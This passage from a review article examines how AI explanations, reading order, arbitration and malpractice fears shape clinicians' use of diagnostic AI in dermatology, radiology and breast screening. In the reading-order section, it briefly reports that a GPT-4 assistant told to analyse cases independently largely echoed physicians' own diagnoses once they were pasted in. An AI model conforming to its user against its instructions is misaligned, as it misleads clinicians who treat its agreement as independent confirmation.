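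That estimate is probably too optimistic for a clinician who is better than the AI there. The results by first answer imply that the students started with the right drug about 60% of the time when the AI was right, but only about 30% when it was wrong. They were often wrong in the same cases as the AI, so they had few right answers to lose. The clinician who is right 80% of the time, independently of the AI, has more right answers to lose. If the four effects in the second table applied to her, the AI's reasons would raise her accuracy by 3.3 points when the AI is right and lower it by 11.8 points when it is wrong.

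| AI's accuracy | Net effect, using the students' averages | Net effect for a clinician who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points | +1.8 points |
| 73% | +3.3 | −0.8 |
| 60% | +1.8 | −2.8 |
| 40% | −0.4 | −5.8 |

For the experienced clinician, the gain from seeing the AI's reasons becomes a loss once the AI's accuracy drops below 78%, which is close to her own. For a clinician who is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 61%. Reasons like these seem to have much the same effect as an instruction to give the AI more weight in every case. These calculations assume that an experienced clinician would respond as the students did, and that the AI's reasons would be just as convincing in its weak area.

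### When good wording counts as evidence

Khanna and colleagues explain their result with a modified version of Bayes' rule. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall equally on the other four drugs, its recommendation should multiply the odds of the recommended drug by 0.73 / (0.27/4) = 10.8. A student who had given that drug 30% should raise it to 82%. In the model, an explanation multiplies the odds again, by

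$$e^{\lambda q}$$

where *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how easily explanations sway the student. If this factor is 2, she goes to 90% instead of 82%.

The extra factor would be justified if better explanations came with better answers. They often do among people, because a colleague who is unsure tends to hesitate and hedge. Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, so *q* is the same on average in both cases. Under that assumption, the student is wrong to count fluency as evidence of accuracy.

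To test the model, the researchers worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. When the AI was right, students behaved as if it were 84% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. The students therefore overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations added three or four percentage points. They responded less to wrong advice than to right advice, so they sensed some of the errors, but the gap was about the same with explanations as without.

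This supports the persuasion account. It fits less well with another of the paper's claims, that explanations impair the ability to tell good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues base that claim on how far the students' answers moved, which increased more after wrong advice. But when the AI was right, students had often favoured the same drug already, so their answers had less room to move.

The reasons also made students more certain of wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, their final answers were about as concentrated as a 91–9 split between two drugs if it gave no reasons, and a 94–6 split if it did. On a ward, that extra certainty could make a clinician less likely to seek a second opinion.

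Half the students saw the AI's two leading drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, and the other half saw only its first choice. Khanna and colleagues expected the percentages to protect students from wrong advice, and the percentages did help. When the AI was wrong, students without explanations chose the right drug 18.2% of the time if they saw percentages and 10.4% if they saw a single recommendation. With explanations, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. The second drug may have helped simply because it was sometimes the right one. Khanna and colleagues concluded that the percentages made explanations more harmful, because explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without them, but that difference could easily be chance.

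The paper recommends giving explanations only to less competent users and reports a 43% larger gain from this policy than from giving everyone explanations. That comparison looks wrong because the policy's gain of 4.7 points applies only to the weaker half of the students. If the stronger half gained nothing, the average gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from giving everyone explanations. Withholding explanations for cases in areas where the clinician is known to outperform the AI has more to recommend it than withholding them from more competent users, though the experiment didn't test it.

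### Lay people and doctors judging skin

Medical students fall between patients and experienced doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both ends of that range in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and confidence score, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, still well below the 83.3% (ten of 12) that the AI scored alone.

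| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that increased the gain from right advice also increased the loss from wrong advice. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons increased the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5. If those effects held at other levels of accuracy, written reasons would hurt more than they helped once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The displays did not differ significantly overall, but written reasons did significantly increase the loss from wrong advice.

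Dermatologists rated the explanations, and lay people found the written ones persuasive even when the dermatologists thought them poor. The text rarely invented a sign. It more often took something ambiguous and matched it to a textbook criterion for melanoma. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that its two halves did not match. A lay reader could look at the photograph, see some asymmetry and feel that she had checked the diagnosis. (The instructions given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.)

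The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with an AI expected to be right on about 79% of them. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised that figure by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the explanation. The physicians gained most from a prediction with no explanation (25.8 points) and least from one with written reasons (17.7 points), though that difference could be due to chance. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

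That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the headline suggests. Wrong advice could hardly lower the accuracy of doctors who were right in only about one case in nine, and the photographs the AI got wrong may have been even harder to diagnose. The doctors' resistance also made them less accurate when the AI was right. Even with its help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, so they must often have ranked the AI's correct answer lower or left it out.

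Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, and the students deferred to the AI more. The researchers classed people as deferential if those people were right only on images where the AI was right. But each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who knows little dermatology may get all of those images wrong without deferring to the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with.

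The doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy better with written reasons from the AI than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

#### Seeing the AI first

Half the participants in each experiment gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's first, answered, and then reconsidered with its output hidden. After both rounds, the two groups were about equally accurate, both among lay people and among doctors.

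Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they saw its answer before forming their own view. Seeing the AI first raised the share of lay people who deferred to it by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who received written reasons. With 153 doctors divided among eight conditions, that is about four people, so it is at most a hint that doctors' ability to resist wrong advice depends on forming their own view first.

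#### An AI trained to perform evenly

Many dermatology systems and many doctors are known to be weaker on darker skin. Xu and colleagues trained the AI for the first experiment under a constraint that pushed it to perform equally well on light and dark skin, which left a gap of 2.1 points. The gap in lay people's accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 points without the AI to 1.7 points with it. The doctors used an AI with a gap of 5.6 points, and the gap in their own accuracy fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points.

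When people defer to an AI, their decisions can take on its evenness or unevenness. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groh and colleagues in which an 84% accurate AI narrowed the gap among primary care physicians, while a 47% accurate one widened it. Neither of Xu's experiments included an AI trained without the constraint, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from it. They do show that shrinking a weak area is an alternative to explaining it.

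### Cases where explanations helped

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display meant to give doctors something they could verify. When the AI proposed a diagnosis for a chest film, the display also showed four films that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The doctor had to recall what the disease looks like and decide whether the new film matched. Twenty-five radiologists and 44 other physicians each read 12 films, three with each of four kinds of display. The AI was right on eight of the 12.

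| Doctors' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples added five points when the AI was right, which could be chance, and nothing when it was wrong. Neither the examples nor the diagnosis alone pushed doctors towards wrong answers, so there was no harm for the examples to reduce. Doctors who were unsure of their diagnosis were right about 30% of the time with the examples and 15% with the diagnosis alone. However, they rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the two groups may have been unsure about different films.

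The design may have failed to expose errors because it showed examples of only one diagnosis. Four films of fluid around the lung help a doctor recognise fluid, but if she suspects a collapsed lobe instead, she would also need to see films of collapsed lobes to judge which set her film resembles more.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians written advice on chest films, some of it with an annotation on the image showing where the problem was. The annotations improved the accuracy of non-specialists (internal and emergency physicians) by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not significant, although they too seemed to benefit on the hardest film. But all of the advice was correct, so a doctor who accepted it without looking at the films would have had a perfect score.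 The experiment therefore shows that annotations help physicians use good advice, but it did not test whether they help physicians reject bad advice.

Specialists have gained as well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% using plain AI and 82.7% using AI that also gave explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The explanations used dermatological terms, so a dermatologist could look for the features they named. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) had found that explanations of this kind raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, which is encouraging but also a reason for caution.

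Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found that the format of an AI's explanations changed how much doctors trusted it but had no significant effect on their accuracy. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that made few errors in some blocks of cases and more in others. The AI's explanations took the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Trust ranged from 3.0 out of 5 with tables to 4.2 with highlighted text.

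The explanations had little room to improve accuracy. The doctors picked from three options after reading the case themselves, and they were right 97.5% of the time with the reliable AI and 95.5% with the unreliable one. Their trust fell from 4.7 to 2.7 when the AI became unreliable, so they had noticed the change. They also took longer, especially with the decision tree, where the average time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spend such extra time verifying the advice. A decision tree may encourage this checking, because a doctor can follow it to the branch where she disagrees. However, every group saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether any of them was better than none.

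### Which displays a clinician can check

None of the experiments that looked at right and wrong advice separately clearly showed that an explanation made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Jabbour's heatmaps did not significantly help clinicians either. The experiments do suggest that an explanation is more likely to be useful if the clinician can compare it with something the AI did not supply.

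A mark on a specific spot meets that condition because the clinician can enlarge the image and look. Confirmed examples partly meet it, and would meet it better if they included her own diagnosis as well as the AI's. Written reasons meet it only for the facts they cite. A plausible diagnosis usually goes wrong in how those facts are weighed, and she can check the weighing only against her own knowledge. A patient, or a doctor outside her field, may not know enough to do that. A heatmap can expose a gross error, such as a model's reliance on the chest drain, but a patch of colour in a sensible place is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

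Xu and colleagues propose showing clinicians more evidence when they disagree with the AI, including similar cases and features that conflict with its answer, but have not tested the idea. Conflicting features seem the most promising addition, because an explanation that only supports the AI's answer will look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

None of these displays helps the radiologist much when the software has found nothing. There is no spot to mark and no diagnosis to illustrate, and a written explanation would probably be that the lung edges look normal. She could check that only by looking again at the deep angle that worried her. A note that the software misses most pneumothoraces in that position would be more useful, because it is based on comparing the software's answers with CT and doesn't come from the software itself.

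## Reading order, second readers and liability when the two disagree

Even with that note on her screen, the radiologist will sometimes disagree with the software, and the hospital needs a procedure for deciding which answer goes into the report. It could show her the AI's result and leave the decision to her. It could have her record her own reading before she sees the result, or have a colleague arbitrate. Or it could let the AI's result stand unless she overrules it and writes down why.

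| Procedure | Cost in time | Error it guards against | Error it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the AI's result, then decides | Little or none | Missing a sign the AI found | Accepting a wrong answer before she has formed her own |
| She records her reading, sees the AI's result and may revise | A second look at each case | Over-reliance | Staying with a wrong first answer |
| A colleague arbitrates | Another reading for each disagreement | A mistake that only one of them made | Mistakes she and the AI share, which never reach the colleague |
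| The AI's verdict stands unless she gives reasons | A written reason for each override | Under-reliance | The AI's errors in its weak area |

### Who answers first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested reading order on 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was instructed to make its own analysis of the case and then summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

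Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and Xu and colleagues also found that order made little difference to overall accuracy. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

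Physicians who saw the AI first were also slightly quicker, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 688. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The AI alone averaged 87%, 12 points more than physicians without it, so a procedure that drew physicians towards its answers would usually help, except where the AI is weak. Answering first did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. Some of the rise may have come from thinking about the case twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

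The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat included them, and 3% when it did not. This happened even though the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used 61 published case records to measure how simulated clinicians' notes affected the diagnoses given by eight language models in 21 configurations. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while seven of the 21 configurations showed no significant drop. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored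 the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on.

If a chatbot has read the physician's answer, its agreement with her proves little, because it based its answer partly on hers. A hospital can avoid this by giving the AI the case without her answer and withholding the result until she has recorded it. Software that analyses only the film doesn't have this problem.

### Sending disagreements to a colleague

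Clinicians have used arbitration longest in breast screening. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of the five services covered by *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three sent only disagreements to arbitration, while two sent every proposed recall.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested what happens to arbitration when an AI replaces the second reader. The researchers used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of experienced readers decided the case. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming an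 arbitration takes five times as long as one ordinary reading.

After arbitration, the results with and without AI were similar. The arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's false alarms but also many of its correct flags. Based on the published rates, arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but it also ruled out recall for about 117 women with cancer whom the first reader, the AI or both had flagged.

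The AI had correctly flagged 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators decided not to recall. In 80 of them, the cancer was found only later, between screenings or at the next one, so these were cancers that a hospital might hope AI would help it detect earlier. But the arbitrators weren't always wrong about what the AI showed them. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators could see the mark but judged the spot harmless.

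*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI in the routine screening of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI recommended recall and they did not, the case went to another human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the 1,345 women whose cases reached this stage and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so a mark from the AI can sometimes lead people to change their minds about an image they have already discussed.

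Of these reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less. The study also recorded why reviewers overruled the AI. In 54% of those cases, earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30%, the marked area looked benign. A hospital can use these records to check later how often each reason was right. Comparing with earlier films may sometimes reassure people wrongly. In the London study, 75% of the cancers that arbitrators overruled had earlier films, compared with about 50% of all the cases arbitrated with AI. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the Aberdeen reviewers missed, because the three-year follow-up isn't complete.

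| Use of AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| London: AI as second reader, humans arbitrate | 7.8 per 1,000, compared with 7.6 | 3.9%, compared with 4.2% | Time down about 40% |
| Aberdeen: extra review when only the AI recommends recall | Up 10.4% | Up 11.3% | Readings up 6% |
| Aberdeen, partly simulated: the same review, with AI as second reader when it agrees that no recall is needed | Up 10.4% | Down 0.8% | Readings down by up to 31% |
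| Denmark: AI-assisted reading in routine use | Up 1 per 1,000 | Down 20.5% | Down 33.5% |

In London, the differences in cancers found and women recalled were not significant. The Danish figures come from de Vries and colleagues, who also summarise two Swedish studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In MASAI, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. That trial found one more cancer per 1,000 women and reduced reading work by 44%. The programmes used different software and rules, so we can't tell from these figures which procedure is best.

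Under a Dutch design, the AI would decide alone when its confidence is high, and radiologists would read the remaining cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced radiologists' work by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* adds that the AI alone would make the recall decision for nearly 20% of women.

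### Choosing the procedure by patient group

*Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (2026) presents a framework that assigns workflows based on the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI and on how much their errors differ. Both may vary between patient groups, so a device with a weak area can require different workflows for different patients.

Suppose again that the clinician is right 80% of the time, and the AI is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of cases in its weak area. The hospital can ask a colleague, who is also right 80% of the time, to arbitrate. In the third column of the table, the colleague's errors are independent of the clinician's. In the last column, the colleague is also wrong in half of the cases the clinician gets wrong, perhaps because they trained the same way and find the same films hard.

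| Procedure | Arbitrations per 1,000 patients | Right answers, colleague's errors independent | Right answers, colleague shares half her errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict always stands | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| AI decides ordinary cases, she decides the weak area | 0 | 880 | 880 |
| AI decides ordinary cases, colleague settles weak-area disagreements | 88 | 886 | 884 |
| Colleague settles all disagreements | 296 | 909 | 868 |

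Sending every disagreement between the clinician and the AI to a colleague for arbitration gives the best results if the colleague's errors are independent of the clinician's. If the colleague shares half of the clinician's errors, arbitration gives worse results than using no arbitrator and following either the clinician or the AI depending on the patient group. In ordinary cases, the AI is usually right when the two disagree, and a colleague who shares the clinician's errors will too often side with the clinician. Where the AI is weak, the clinician is usually right, so such a colleague does less harm and still catches some of the clinician's errors.

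No arbitrator would see the 32 patients in every 1,000 for whom the clinician and the AI give the same wrong answer. That number would rise if their errors overlapped more, which is realistic, since the Dutch researchers told AuntMinnieEurope that radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was unsure about.

An essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 takes the argument for the AI's verdict further. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, people who step in to correct it are likely to make its results worse. That applies to the ordinary cases in the example, but not to those in the area where the AI is weak.

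RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* suggests that a trauma centre might let AI read chest films first overnight and have doctors read first when they teach residents. A hospital could also vary the order by patient group. With the pneumothorax software, the radiologist would read first for patients lying flat, whom the hospital might identify by the ward that ordered the film. She would record her reading before seeing the software's result. If the software marked a spot she had passed over, she would look again. If she suspected air at the base of the lung and the software marked nothing, she would disregard the missing mark and settle the question herself or with a CT.

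### What jurors and patients punish

A clinician also has to consider how others will judge her decision, which can pull her away from the answer the evidence supports. Besides the concern for reputation that Li and colleagues describe, she may fear a lawsuit or a dissatisfied patient.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Brown radiology researcher Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 participants. He warns that a radiologist who misses something AI correctly found could fare worse in court than one who misses it without using AI. Bettelheim's Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports that 72.9% of the experiment's mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist rejected a brain bleed the AI had flagged. For a missed lung cancer, the figure was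 78.7%. In both cases, jurors sided with the patient less often if the AI had also missed the abnormality.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether reading order matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They asked 282 people to consider an emergency patient whose CT scan showed bleeding in the brain. The AI flagged it, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought he had failed in his duty of care. When he had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) thought so.

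The gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the reason for it is unclear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. The second suggestion doesn't fit the story, because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the machine. Jurors may have given credit for looking twice, whatever the order. Testing this would require an experiment that included a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result on the screen both times.

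In these stories a patient was harmed, and the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so jurors never saw how often a radiologist is right to dismiss a flag. In Aberdeen, further review found cancer in only 11 of the 1,345 women whom the AI alone had flagged. Readers who dismissed all of these flags would, on the evidence so far, have been right more than 99% of the time, but only the women with cancer would have had reason to sue. If fear of those lawsuits led readers to recall everyone the AI flagged, the recall rate would rise from about 4.5% to 17%. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, where doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves.

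Patients may push in the same direction. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a screening scan had found a small nodule in their lung. When the radiologist recommended another scan in six months and no AI was involved, 63% chose to follow that advice. When an AI had recommended immediate further testing, only 48% chose to follow the same advice from the radiologist. Participants also rated the radiologist lower when the AI disagreed, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5.

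Participants did not penalise a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI. That result is harder to interpret, because the study had no group in which a radiologist without AI recommended immediate testing. Some participants may have been happy with the advice because they wanted the test, especially the 40% who said they generally preferred active medical care. No participant learned whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

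Where the software is weak because it raises many false alarms, the radiologist should often dismiss its marks, but jurors and patients seem to punish that decision. Where it tends to miss disease, she should often investigate even when it marks nothing. Patients seem not to mind that, but jurors' leniency when the AI also missed the abnormality gives her less reason to do it.

#### When the disagreement is about treatment

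Treatment decisions add another consideration, because the AI may recommend nonstandard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

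The table arranges the ratings of 1,202 US adults by the dose the patient received.

| | Physician followed the AI | Physician rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Patient received a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Rejecting the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 whichever dose the patient received, and departing from standard care lowered it by 0.29. The physician most exposed to liability was therefore the one who rejected the AI's advice and departed from standard care. A physician who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the standard dose was rated about the same as one who accepted that advice (5.03 and 5.16).

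German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. Like lay people, the physicians thought that when the AI recommended standard care, rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it, with average ratings of 5.31 and 6.03. Still, all the average ratings, including those for rejection, were above the middle of the scale.

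### Whether a record of the weak area would protect her

Suppose the pneumothorax software marks a line near the top of the lung. The radiologist sees that the line continues outside the chest, so she judges it to be a skin fold and overrules the software. She notes in her report that the software is known to mark skin folds as collapsed lung. If she is wrong and the patient sues, would the note help her?

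The closest evidence comes from experiments in which mock jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when researchers told them the AI's error rate. That rate described the AI in general, and the jurors learned it after the event. The experiments didn't test an error rate for one group of patients, a warning the hospital had sent to its staff, or a note the radiologist wrote at the time. According to Bettelheim, experts say there are few legal precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology.

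The rest is conjecture. An error rate for the kind of film in question should be more persuasive than an overall one, because it bears directly on whether she had good reason to doubt the mark. Her note would probably help more if it also described what she saw, such as "the line continues outside the chest", because that shows she looked at this particular mark. "The AI is unreliable on these films" could excuse dismissing any mark. The double-reading experiment gives some indirect support for including the description, since jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had visibly taken more care.

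The same record could count against her. If she missed a pneumothorax on a film of a patient lying flat because she accepted the software's finding of nothing, jurors might normally be lenient because the software missed it too. But the patient's lawyer could produce the hospital's warning that an unmarked film of this kind does not rule out a pneumothorax. A recorded first reading carries a similar risk. If she wrote "possible pneumothorax" and then deleted it because the software marked nothing, the record would show that she was right before she deferred to the software. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

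Clinicians can't solve this problem alone, because often only the manufacturer or the hospital can measure where the software is weak. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products cause harm and to require manufacturers to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. In a known weak area, the disclosure rule would matter more than the liability shield, because a clinician can't cite a weakness nobody has told her about.
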